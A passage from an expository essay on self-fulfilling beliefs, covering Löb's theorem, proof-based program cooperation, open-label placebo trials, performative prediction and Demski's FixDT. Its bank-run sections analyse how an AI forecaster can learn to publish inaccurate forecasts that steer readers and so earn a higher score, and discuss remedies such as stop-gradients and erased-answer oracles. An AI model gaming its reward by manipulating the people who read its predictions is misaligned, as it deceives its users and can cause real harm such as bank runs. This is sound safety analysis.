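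Löb's theorem is the same argument with "provable" in place of "believed". If a suitable formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. The system doesn't need a native, because Kurt Gödel showed how to write arithmetical sentences about their own provability. For any claim q, his method gives a sentence k provably equivalent to "if k is provable, then q". Smullyan calls a reasoner *reflexive* if he has such a sentence for every claim. A reflexive patient would believe in the cure as soon as he believed his doctor.

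The logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that amounts to "I am provable" is provable. It could apparently be either true and provable or false and unprovable, and for several years nobody knew which. M. H. Löb used his theorem to show that it is provable. The theorem applies because "If this sentence is provable, then it is true" follows directly from what the sentence means.

### Why the patient can't remain in doubt

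A patient who thinks in credences can remain in doubt. If his response function is like the climber's, it has a high fixed point and a low one. At the low one, he can correctly say, "I doubt that the cure will work, so it probably won't."

Smullyan's patient can't reason this way, because he can't consistently know that he will go on doubting. Suppose he came to believe "I will never believe that the cure will work". In elementary logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so he would also believe "if I believe that the cure will work, it will", without the doctor's help. If he is reflexive, then by Löb's theorem he will believe that the cure will work, which contradicts his original belief. The same argument applies to every claim, so there is no claim that a consistent reasoner of this kind can be sure he will never believe.

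The two patients therefore differ in their self-knowledge. The gloomy patient knows that his credence is low, and he uses this to calculate the cure's chance of working. Smullyan's patient notices the beliefs he has, but none of his four abilities lets him notice the ones he lacks. If he is reflexive, he can't gain that ability without contradicting himself. Sentences like X also made full self-knowledge impossible in the last case.

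He can't consistently believe that he is consistent either, because that would mean believing that he will never believe a contradiction. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, restated for reasoners. Smullyan also describes a reasoner with a self-fulfilling fear: he believes that believing himself consistent would make him inconsistent. If he then came to believe himself consistent, he would notice this and conclude that he was inconsistent. Holding both beliefs would make him inconsistent, as he feared.

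The derivation also requires that his beliefs lose no strength when he combines them. Suppose "believing" something meant having a credence of at least 0.9 in it. He could then have a credence of 0.9 in both p and "if p, then q", but only 0.8 in q. He would believe both premises but not the conclusion, so he would lack the first ability. Proofs don't weaken in this way, since anything that follows from two proved statements is provable.

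A few philosophers question the logic itself. A letter to the editors of Inference describes a proposal by Graham Priest to block Löb's theorem by giving up one of two rules. One is *modus ponens*, the rule that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true. The other is *contraction*, the rule that if A implies that A implies B, then A implies B. In effect, contraction lets a reasoner use the same assumption twice. The patient does this in line 5, where "I believe he is a knight" enters through both line 3 and line 4. Logicians who reject standard logic give up contraction more often than *modus ponens*, but the letter's objection is that this seems to leave a weaker arithmetic than people expect.

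### Proof and belief

Löb's theorem applies to the climber's belief that he will fail as well as to his belief that he will succeed, so it doesn't settle his case in James's favour. A reflexive reasoner of type 4 who knows that a belief is self-fulfilling will end up holding it. Both of the climber's beliefs would be self-fulfilling. If he were such a reasoner and knew this, he would conclude that he will succeed and also that he will fail.

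A real climber can know this without contradicting himself, because he thinks of the two beliefs as states he might end up in. Smullyan's patient avoids the contradiction only because his doctor mentions just one of the beliefs. If the doctor added that the cure would fail if the patient believed it would, the patient would have to disbelieve the doctor or become inconsistent.

Ordinary belief also differs from proof in how people trust it. A woman in a windowless office may think that if she comes to believe it is raining, it will be raining, because she would believe it only after looking outside. This is sensible, and it gives her no reason to think it is raining now. Smullyan calls a reasoner *modest* if he believes "if I believe p, then p" only when he already believes p. By Löb's theorem, every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest. If the woman were such a reasoner, trusting her beliefs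 about rain in this way would commit her to believing that it is raining.

People can also change their minds, whereas a proof remains a proof. Smullyan's B covers everything the patient believes at any time, and the patient never gives up a belief. A real patient might believe in the cure on Monday and doubt it by Thursday. The doctor doesn't specify how long the belief has to last, so the statement doesn't cover this case.

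Finally, the theorem guarantees only that the patient will believe he will recover. If the doctor was wrong, the patient will still have rheumatism, even though he is certain he will recover.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

The theorem applies more directly to computer programs, which can search for actual proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies games in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. One such program, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches all strings of up to n characters for a valid proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

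When DUPOC plays against a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends in turn on what the other can prove about it. Critch and colleagues described this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After a few minutes of discussion, about 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

In fact both programs cooperate if n is large enough. Let P be "the two programs cooperate".

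1. Suppose P has a proof of at most n characters. Each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate, so P is true.
2. Anyone who reads the code can verify step 1. So "if P has a short proof, then P" is itself provable.
3. A version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of the length of proofs, which Critch published in 2019, then implies that P has a proof, and that it is short enough for the programs to find when n is large.
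4. The programs find it and cooperate.

The programs' code guarantees that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation, just as the doctor said that belief in the cure would lead to a cure. The proof of Löb's theorem again relies on a sentence like k, in this case "if this sentence is verified, the programs will cooperate", so the reasoning doesn't go on forever, with each program examining the other's examination of itself.

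Suppose the programs play the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma from the last case. If a person's opponent has submitted DUPOC, she can get 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, by submitting DUPOC too. If she submits a program that always defects, she gets only 1, because DUPOC won't find a proof that her program cooperates. No program can get her the 4 that a lone defector gets, as long as the proof system never proves anything false. So even a causal decision theorist could choose DUPOC here, because her choice of program affects what the other program does.

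An easier way to make copies cooperate is to write a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but then a trivial difference between two programs would prevent cooperation. DUPOC cooperates with a wide range of programs that differ from it, as long as it can verify that they will cooperate. It may defect against a cooperative program whose code is too complicated to analyse.

Another program cooperates if it can prove a weaker statement, "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". Critch and colleagues prove that two such programs also cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision might seem to have to wait for the other's.

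The theorem can equally well produce defection. CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and defects only if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. It looks friendlier than DUPOC, yet two copies of it defect when n is large. If there is a short proof that they defect, they find it and defect, so Löb's theorem applies to defection. With a small n, CUPOD is merely naive. If n is 10, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, since no proof of that fact fits into ten characters. If n is a billion, it finds a proof and defects. (Löb's theorem can also lead a program astray when it uses proofs to choose among its own actions, as the case of the option never tried explains.)

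Critch and colleagues also give a probabilistic version, to show that the result doesn't require the programs to cooperate with certainty. In this version, a program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large n, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, that is at least 0.8, or at least 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

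This version allows for uncertain behaviour, but each program still acts on a proof. A program that estimated its opponent's chance of cooperating from past games could be in the gloomy patient's position. If two such programs each predicted that the other would defect, both would defect, and both predictions would be correct.

Real programs also have limited time, and DUPOC's search takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer, so it can't try every string in practice. If the programmers put the right proof first in the search, both programs can finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that cleverer search methods would let an ordinary computer do this, but leave the problem open.

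### Companies that predict their own cooperation

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use the same argument. They imagine two institutions, each disposed to cooperate once it knows the other will. Representatives inspect the other side's policies, culture and staff, and record what they find. Both institutions then sign a "cooperative affidavit", which predicts that they will cooperate. Members of each institution can read it, see that the other side will cooperate, and so cooperate themselves.

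The affidavit contains no penalties and isn't a contract. It justifies its prediction partly by citing the prediction itself, and Löb's theorem shows that some circular arguments of this kind are valid. The outcome depends mostly on the inspections and the cooperative policies, which the document only triggers. Economic models of self-fulfilling prophecies usually have people interact repeatedly, or assume that they know each other's strategies without explaining how. Here, institutions that can inspect each other need to meet only once.

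The same openness could harm institutions that resemble CUPOD. Two companies may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they open their records, each may find reason to expect betrayal and betray the other first. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to consider adopting DUPOC-like policies before they reveal how they work.

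The advice is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it for human institutions. Critch and colleagues say their results require a reasoner that can describe computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources they use. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. A company's managers arguably have them too, but managers can also read the affidavit and doubt it, and then nothing forces them to cooperate. If both sides doubt it, their doubts are correct. The affidavit's argument is also more direct than the known proof of Löb's theorem, because the affidavit refers to itself instead of using a special sentence like k. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a similarly direct proof of the theorem exists, but don't provide one.

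### How well belief works in real patients

Smullyan's doctor doesn't deceive his patient, and doctors can be equally open about real placebos. In an *open-label* placebo trial, patients know that their pills contain no drug. Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, ran such a trial with 80 people who had irritable bowel syndrome, a long-lasting condition that causes abdominal pain and changes in bowel habits. They randomly assigned 37 people to take placebo pills twice a day for three weeks and the other 43 to receive no pills. Both groups spent similar amounts of time with a warm, supportive doctor or nurse.

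Before learning which group they were in, all the patients heard a 15-minute explanation that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body can respond to pills automatically, as Pavlov's dogs responded to a bell, that a positive attitude helps but isn't necessary, and that taking the pills faithfully is essential. After three weeks, 22 of the 37 patients taking placebos (59%) reported adequate relief, compared with 15 of the 43 others (35%). On a seven-point scale where 4 means "no change" and 5 means "slightly improved", the placebo group averaged 5.0 and the others 3.9.

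The difference is large, but the trial was small. Judging from the numbers of patients, the true gap in relief could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 46 percentage points. The patients had answered advertisements for a "mind-body" study, so they may have been more receptive than most people.

Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, combined 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants. They measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means that the average participant taking placebos did better than the average control by half the usual spread between people. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

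| Comparisons included | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| Patients with a diagnosed condition | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Generally healthy volunteers | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| Self-reported outcomes | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective outcomes | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| Explanation encouraged positive expectations | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Explanation did not | 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.46 |

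Two earlier reviews of patients found effects of 0.88 and 0.72, so the estimate has fallen as researchers have run more trials. Fendel and colleagues rated only two of the 60 trials as having a low risk of bias, mostly because participants knew which treatment they were getting and then rated their own symptoms. Someone who has spent three weeks taking pills from a kind doctor may report feeling better partly out of politeness or hope, in which case the belief would affect their answers more than their illness.

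An asthma trial shows how far patients' reports of relief can diverge from measurements of their breathing. According to *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop*, Kaptchuk presented a study of 46 patients in which the amount of air they could force out of their lungs improved by 20.1% with the drug albuterol, but by only about 7.5% with a placebo inhaler, fake acupuncture or no treatment. Yet the patients reported 50% relief with albuterol, 45% with the placebo inhaler, 46% with the fake acupuncture and 21% with no treatment. These placebos weren't open-label, so the patients had more reason to expect them to work.

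How much this matters depends on the illness. Pain is a feeling, so a patient who really feels less of it is better. An asthma patient who feels better but can't breathe any better may put off treatment she needs. There is also little evidence on objective outcomes in sick people. In the trials Fendel and colleagues reviewed, 61 of the 66 objective outcomes came from generally healthy volunteers, who had less room to improve.

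It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from belief. Researchers in the irritable bowel trial waited until the end to ask patients whether they had expected the pills to work, and did so in an open-ended questionnaire. Fendel and colleagues classified trials by what the researchers told participants, which is only an indirect guide to what the participants believed. Effects were larger when researchers encouraged positive expectations, but only eight comparisons lacked such encouragement, and the difference could be due to chance. *Placebos as a Source of Agency* lists conditioning and social support as other possible causes, along with theories about how the brain predicts the body's state.

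The figures from the irritable bowel trial give a rough idea of the response function. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the patients taking placebos were certain of relief, the others were certain of no relief, and belief caused the whole difference between the groups. If the chance of relief rises linearly with credence, then f(p) is about 0.35 + 0.24p. Its only fixed point is about 0.46, and it is attracting. Like the student facing her exam, a patient with this curve couldn't cure herself just by being certain, and if she repeatedly corrected her credence, it would settle at about 0.46.

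The real curve could be much steeper. If the two groups' average credences differed by only 0.3, the same gap in relief would imply a slope of about 0.8. To measure the slope, researchers would have to ask patients at the start how likely they thought relief was, then compare their answers with the outcomes.

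## The bank-run forecast: predictions that move what they predict

A published forecast can affect thousands of people at once, whereas a placebo affects only the person who takes it. The two 1954 papers mentioned earlier used Brouwer's theorem to show that a correct forecast can exist even if people's reactions to it change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the price of a commodity whose suppliers read the forecast, and Herbert Simon considered an election whose voters read the polls.

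Suppose (with invented numbers) that a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a poll. For each point above 50% that a published forecast gives her, she loses a fifth of a point because some of her supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 55%, she gets 54%, but if the pollster publishes 54.2%, she gets 54.2%. So a correct public forecast exists, though it differs from the correct private one. The proofs require only that the quantities are bounded and respond continuously to the forecast.

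Finding the correct forecast is harder. If only half the voters believe the pollster, the poll's effect halves and the correct forecast becomes 54.5%. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the correct forecast differs with each degree of public trust. A forecaster who doesn't know how far people will believe her may never find the right one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in his model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

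Palacio-Vera's own model has two kinds of people, both of whom revise their expectations after each mistake. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors who withdraw their money because they think others will. With enough hermits, a forecaster who can predict the outcome privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how much people trust her. With only trackers, her public forecast can come true as long as everyone believes it, even if she could not have predicted the outcome privately.

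### The newspaper and the bank

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of the second kind. A newspaper uses an AI system to forecast whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The slopes of f there are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so the outer two attract nearby forecasts and the middle one repels them. If the newspaper publishes 0.7, the chance of a run is 0.718, and repeated correction moves the forecast up toward 0.9. If it publishes 0.5, the chance is 0.476, and repeated correction moves the forecast down toward 0.1.

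Suppose the newspaper's owner pays the forecaster using a *proper scoring rule*, which gives an honest forecast the highest expected payment as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. One such rule, the quadratic score, pays 1 minus twice the squared error used in the climber's case. A forecast of p therefore earns 1 − 2(1 − p)² if there is a run and 1 − 2p² if there isn't.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
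|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The accurate forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer making a run unlikely to making it likely. But an inaccurate forecast earns the highest score. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 0.946, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.892.

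The extra score comes from making the outcome easier to predict. If the forecaster moves from 0.9 to 0.91, the chance of a run rises to about 0.906, so the forecast is off by about 0.004. The penalty depends on the square of the error, so this lowers the score by only about 0.00003. But a run is now slightly easier to predict, which raises the score by about 0.01. Emily could make a similar trade in Greaves's example with the imps, but she needed beliefs about several children to gain from it, while the forecaster needs only one forecast.

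### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule removes the problem in general. For any strictly proper rule (one under which honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence) and any fixed point between 0 and 1, there is a response function with only that fixed point under which a different forecast scores higher. This holds even if the public's reaction always changes by less than the forecast does. They also show that if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it expresses complete certainty.

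The student facing her exam shows how bad this can get. Her curve was f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, with one fixed point at 0.5. Suppose a tutor publishes her chance of passing and she believes him. An honest forecast of 0.5 gives him an expected quadratic score of 0.5, the lowest available. Announcing that she will certainly pass gives him 0.6, although her chance is then only 0.8, and announcing that she will certainly fail also gives him 0.6. If the slope of her curve were below 0.5, the honest forecast would have the highest expected score.

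There is a limit to the error. For two outcomes, a proper scoring rule corresponds to a curve G(p), the expected score of an honest forecaster when the chance is p. The slope of G measures how much she gains by making the event more likely, and its curvature measures how severely the rule punishes misreporting. At a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1, these pressures balance, and the size of the error equals

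slope of f × (slope of G ÷ curvature of G),

ignoring signs. For the quadratic score, the part in brackets is just the distance of the forecast from 0.5. The best forecast on the calm side of the bank's curve is 0.031, where f has a slope of about 0.11. The distance from 0.5 is 0.469, and the two multiply to give the error of 0.051 in the table.

It follows that the error is never more than half the steepest slope of f. If that slope is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the slope also limits how far the forecast can be from it. With a slope of 0.2, the forecast must be within 0.125 of the fixed point. With a slope of 0.5, the limit is 0.5, which rules out very little. A logarithmic score, the kind developers use to train language models, limits the error more tightly, to about 0.22 times the slope. But small errors matter more for rare events. A forecast of 0.001 for a disaster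 whose chance is 0.01 is off by only 0.009, yet it understates the danger tenfold.

The designer can shrink the error by choosing a G whose slope grows exponentially, like e^(Kp). The bracketed part of the formula is then 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error as small as she likes. The bank's curve is never steeper than about 1.25, so K = 125 keeps the error below 0.01.

The drawback is that, with K = 125, the rule penalizes a small error near a probability of 2/3 about a billion times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another. An AI system trained this way might barely learn to forecast in the range where errors are penalized lightly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule offering such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

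Even this repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the forecaster divides her probability among a run on the first bank, a run on the second and no run. She can misreport by shifting some probability from the first bank to the second, say, with hardly any change in how the rule values her forecast. If readers respond to that shift by making one of the outcomes much more likely, she gains more from the easier prediction than she loses by misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any proper rule there is some public whose reactions would reward misreporting in this way. But their proof guarantees an error of only about 1.3% of the steepness of the public's response when that steepness is low.

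A simulation tested how large the errors are in less contrived cases. It used 1,000 random linear response functions with five outcomes and found the best forecast under the quadratic score in the 948 runs that finished. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving 0.07 of probability from one outcome to another. In the worst quarter of cases, the distance was above 0.138. The error correlated more strongly with the position of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the public's reaction (0.31). The functions weren't chosen to resemble a real public, so these figures show only that large errors don't require a specially designed case.

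### Training that leads to accurate forecasts

The forecaster misreports because she chooses the forecast and its effect together. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore study methods in which she chooses the forecast while treating its effect as fixed.

Suppose the newspaper publishes 0.7 and the chance of a run becomes 0.718. The trainers ask which forecast would have scored best if the chance had been 0.718 regardless of what was published. Since the rule is proper, the answer is 0.718, so they move the system toward that and repeat. This is the same repeated correction as in the student and football team examples, and it can only settle at a fixed point. Programmers can get the same effect with a *stop-gradient*, which makes the training software ignore the forecast's effect on the outcome when it works out how to adjust the system. A post on the AI Alignment Forum states this result in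 its title, *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

Under suitable conditions, ordinary training on outcomes as they arrive ends near a fixed point by default. After each forecast, the software checks whether there was a run and adjusts the system to give what happened a higher probability. In a prediction market where each trader is small, none can profit much by moving the price to change the outcome, and the equilibrium price is also close to a fixed point.

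Training by trial and error, by contrast, can teach the system to steer its readers. If the trainers let it try many forecasts, record the average score of each and keep the best, it will discover that forecasting a run with certainty earns 0.892. Several common reinforcement-learning methods work this way. Engineers can also introduce the same incentive without noticing if they train many versions of a system by a safe method and then keep the one with the highest total score, since that version may be the best at steering its readers. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that good incentives in training don't guarantee good behaviour afterwards, because the system may have learned a different objective that happened to fit the training examples.

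### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers usually call this problem *performative prediction*, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. "Performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologise", performs an action. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work since then.

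The forecast here is a whole model, such as a formula that estimates whether each applicant will repay a loan. Once a bank starts using the model, people respond, and the data change. A borrower whom the model rates as risky gets a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other applicants change their payment habits to get a better rating. If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the bank uses them, the bank can aim for either of two things:

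- a *performatively stable* model, which is the best model for the data D(θ) that it produces, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged;
- a *performatively optimal* model, which has a lower average error on its own data than any other model would have on its own.

A stable model corresponds to a fixed point such as 0.9, and an optimal one to the forecast that a run is certain. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining finds a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and people's reactions are mild enough. Checking that a model is stable requires only that model and its data, while checking that it is optimal requires knowing how people would react to every other model.

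Kehrenberg and colleagues write that the optimal model is typically more desirable than the stable one because its error is lower. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stability because only a stable forecast is honest in their setting. The loan example is a reason to be cautious about the first view. If a high interest rate raises a borrower's chance of default from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected squared error of an accurate forecast falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The lender has then reduced its model's error by making the borrower much more likely to default.

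Low error can be the wrong goal even when everyone wants the forecast to have an effect. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, a student whose predicted chance of graduating was 0.3 may well graduate. The prediction then looks poor, even though it helped the student graduate. A district that chose its model by accuracy alone could end up with one whose predictions changed nothing.

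Much of the recent theory concerns what an organisation can learn from data that its own predictions have altered. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish effects on a sample, such as an app's existing users, from effects on the population, such as everyone who might use it. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the reverse, so the app looks accurate in tests but fails when it spreads. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how far accuracy in the sample and the population can differ. They find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning about it, but they also show that retraining on the altered sample can tighten these limits. They illustrate the results with real data on assigning people to job training.

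Other recent work is about what institutions should do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes rating a predictive model by how strongly it can change its surroundings and how serious the changes would be. A bank-run forecast would rate high on both, while a film recommendation might change what people watch without much harm.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for stable points altogether. It argues that all applied machine learning changes what it predicts, so institutions should stay continuously involved instead of looking for an equilibrium. Its examples from economics include the Black-Scholes-Merton model of option prices, which, as the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo argued, became true partly because traders used it. (What such a success proves about a theory comes up with the option never tried.)

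The objection has some force against the basic mathematical setting, in which the public has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first. Real depositors remember last month's false alarm, so the newspaper's response function can change after every forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that researchers have extended the setting to allow for memory. But continuous involvement still requires the idea of a fixed point, because an editor who reviews the forecasts every morning has to ask whether today's figure will be accurate once people have read it.

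### Who picks the fixed point

Even an honest newspaper has to publish 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and its choice partly decides whether the bank survives. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a start-up builds a machine for predicting everything. An intern points out that people will act on its answers, so sometimes several predictions will be valid, each leading to a different future. The founder suggests letting the machine pick one at random. The intern replies that companies and nations may depend on the choice, so the machine should pick the prediction that leads to the best future.

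The intern's proposal gives up much of what made the machine attractive. Some researchers favour *oracle AI*, meaning systems that only answer questions, because such a system doesn't pursue goals of its own in the world. A machine that picks the best future needs a view about what is good and uses its predictions to bring that about. (An agent whose own belief moves it is in a better position to choose this way, as the robot case explains.)

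Without such a view, the forecaster's choice depends on the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper rule, the fixed point with the best score is always the lowest or the highest, which rules out 0.6. Under the exponential rule, the stakes grow with the probability of a run, so the forecaster scores best at the fixed point just above 0.9. If the designer reverses the rule so that the stakes grow with the probability of calm, the forecaster scores best at the one just below 0.1. The designer can thus protect the bank by her choice of rule, provided she knows in advance which outcome is better.

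When a system repeatedly corrects its forecast, the starting point determines where the forecast ends up. Oesterheld and colleagues think this process is probably safer, because the system isn't selecting a future for any purpose. But it can still lead to a bad outcome. In Demski's example, a news network gradually comes to predict more and more bank runs, and a simple curve shows how this could happen.

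Suppose that 5% of the time a run starts whatever the network reports, and that otherwise the chance of a run equals the published forecast. Then f(p) = 0.05 + 0.95p, and the only fixed point is 1. The network first forecasts 0.05, which was accurate until people heard it. Publishing that forecast raises the chance to 0.0975, so the network updates its forecast to match, which raises the chance again. The forecast passes 0.5 after 13 corrections and 0.9 after 44, even though each correction is a reasonable response to the evidence and nobody at the network wants a run.

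Stuart Armstrong makes the general point in the title of a 2019 post, *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad*. Accuracy doesn't limit the harm, because a correct forecast that every bank will fail scores as well as a correct forecast that every bank will survive. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people could restrict a forecaster that reports fixed points to cases with a single, desirable fixed point. The news network's case has a single fixed point, but it is undesirable, and the staff would have to know f to find that out.

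### Forecasting as if nobody will read it

The main proposed remedy, described by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke (2017) in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, is to have an oracle predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A random device occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it, and the trainers score the oracle only on those occasions. Because nobody reads the scored answers, they can't influence depositors, and the oracle does best by reporting the chance of a run in a world without the forecast. That chance is a single number, so the oracle has no fixed points to choose among.

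If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the trainers need about 100,000 forecasts to collect 1,000 scored examples, and readers get no answer on those 1,000 occasions. Erasing a larger share speeds up training but makes the service less useful.

A larger problem is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, while readers usually want to know what will happen once the forecast is published. Suppose the chance of a run without any forecast is 0.2. If the newspaper publishes 0.2, the bank's curve gives an actual chance of about 0.16, so the figure is no longer accurate once readers have seen it. The error could be much larger where people react more strongly. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert who all see that a country road is the fastest way home. If the navigation system predicts journey times as though nobody will follow its advice,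 it sends everyone down that road and jams it.

For the school district, however, the unread forecast is the right one, because a teacher deciding whom to help wants to know which students would fail to graduate without help. The remedy suits people who want a warning they can act on, but not people who want to know what will happen after everyone has reacted.

With a language model, a suitable prompt might achieve the same thing more easily. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat such a model as predicting what a set of "cameras" would record, where the cameras are the processes that collect its training text. Prompting *conditions* the model, which means it predicts what would probably come next if the cameras had recorded the prompt. They argue that careful conditioning is the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work out of such systems.

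They assume that the predictor is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as possible and doesn't sacrifice one to make later ones easier. A myopic forecaster wouldn't start a run today to make tomorrow's banking news more predictable. But it could still announce that a run is certain, because the announcement can help cause the run and so raise that forecast's own score. To prevent this, the system must also ignore how each forecast affects the outcome it predicts, as it does under a stop-gradient.

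An editor might try to remove the influence by prompting the model with a front page that carries no forecast and asking for the next day's news. But a prompt can specify only observations, and the model infers whatever would best explain them. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model given the news that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model may infer that he has gone home to his family, but with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer that there has been an earthquake. Similarly, a model given a newspaper without its usual bank forecast may infer that the editor withheld it because the bank was in trouble, and so predict a run.

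A forecast can also have influence that the prompt doesn't mention. Hubinger and colleagues are especially concerned about models that end up predicting the output of other AI systems without their users realising it. If a rival newspaper uses a similar model, removing the first newspaper's forecast from the imagined world leaves the rival's in it. The model must still predict what the rival will publish and how depositors will react. If the rival's model is doing the same, either a calm or an alarming forecast could again be correct.

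## The robot whose motor follows its beliefs: choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

The bank-run forecaster's prediction affected whether the bank survived, although its reward did not depend on the bank. An agent that cares about the outcome could choose its prediction for its effect on that outcome. In *FixDT*, Demski imagines a robot whose builders have wired its motor to its own credence that the motor will turn on. In one version, the motor turns on whenever that credence is above a threshold, say 0.5. The robot is then right whether it is sure the motor will run or sure it won't. If it needs the motor to reach its charger, it should believe that the motor will run.

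*Fixed-point decision theory* (FixDT) turns this advice into a general rule. Scott Garrabrant named it, and Demski credits him and several colleagues with most of the ideas.

### Accurate first, then useful

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of credences, which is a bad way for this robot to begin. If it happens to start out sure that the motor will stay off, it is right and has no reason to change. A FixDT agent starts instead with a map, which is a response function for everything at once. The map takes a complete set of credences and returns the probabilities that would be correct if the agent held them. The agent must then satisfy two constraints, in this order:

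1. The *epistemic constraint*: it must settle on a fixed point, meaning credences that the map returns unchanged.
2. The *instrumental constraint*: among the fixed points, it must pick the one with the highest expected value.

The climber's fixed points were 0.3 and 0.9. Under FixDT he should choose 0.9, because he is better off surviving, and the football team should likewise be sure of winning. The student facing her exam has only one fixed point, 0.5, so she has no choice of belief, however much she wants to pass. The epistemic constraint also keeps Emily from taking her bribe in the garden of imps, as Reaber's requirement did.

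A spiteful builder could wire the motor to run only when the robot's credence is below 0.5. No credence would then be accurate, and the robot would be in the same position as the employee with the insecure boss. FixDT avoids this by requiring the map to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point. A builder can still install a sharp switch, but Demski argues that the map describes how the agent thinks its credences affect the world, and that continuity reflects a limit on how exactly the agent knows those credences. The robot can therefore represent the switch only as a steep fall from 1 to 0, with a fixed point on the slope. A continuous version of the climber's curve would have a steep rise near 0.8, which would add a third, repelling fixed point there.

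Maps can also represent partial knowledge. Suppose one hypothesis says only that the motor has a 0.2 chance of running, and another says only that a warning light comes on exactly when the motor runs. The robot's overall map is a weighted average of the two. Whatever the weights, the robot satisfies both hypotheses if it assigns credence 0.2 to the motor running and 0.2 to the light being on, and is certain that the two always agree. Averaging two ordinary probability distributions would only give a compromise between two complete descriptions of the world.

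### Actions as beliefs that the world obeys

In standard decision theory, an agent forms its credences and then picks the best action from a list. An agent that used FixDT to choose its credences and then picked an action would be deciding twice. Wiring the motor to the credence removes the second decision, because the credence the robot chooses determines what the motor does.

The robot then needs no list of actions, because its motor is a part of the world that responds to its credences. Demski treats his own fingers and a general's troops alike, since his fingers type what he expects them to type and the troops go where the general expects them to go. This view suits an embedded agent like Emmy, who has no clearly defined output channels. He treats observation similarly, as a hypothesis that adjusts the agent's credences by looking at the world. Under some extra assumptions, giving this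 hypothesis unlimited weight has the same effect as a Bayesian update.

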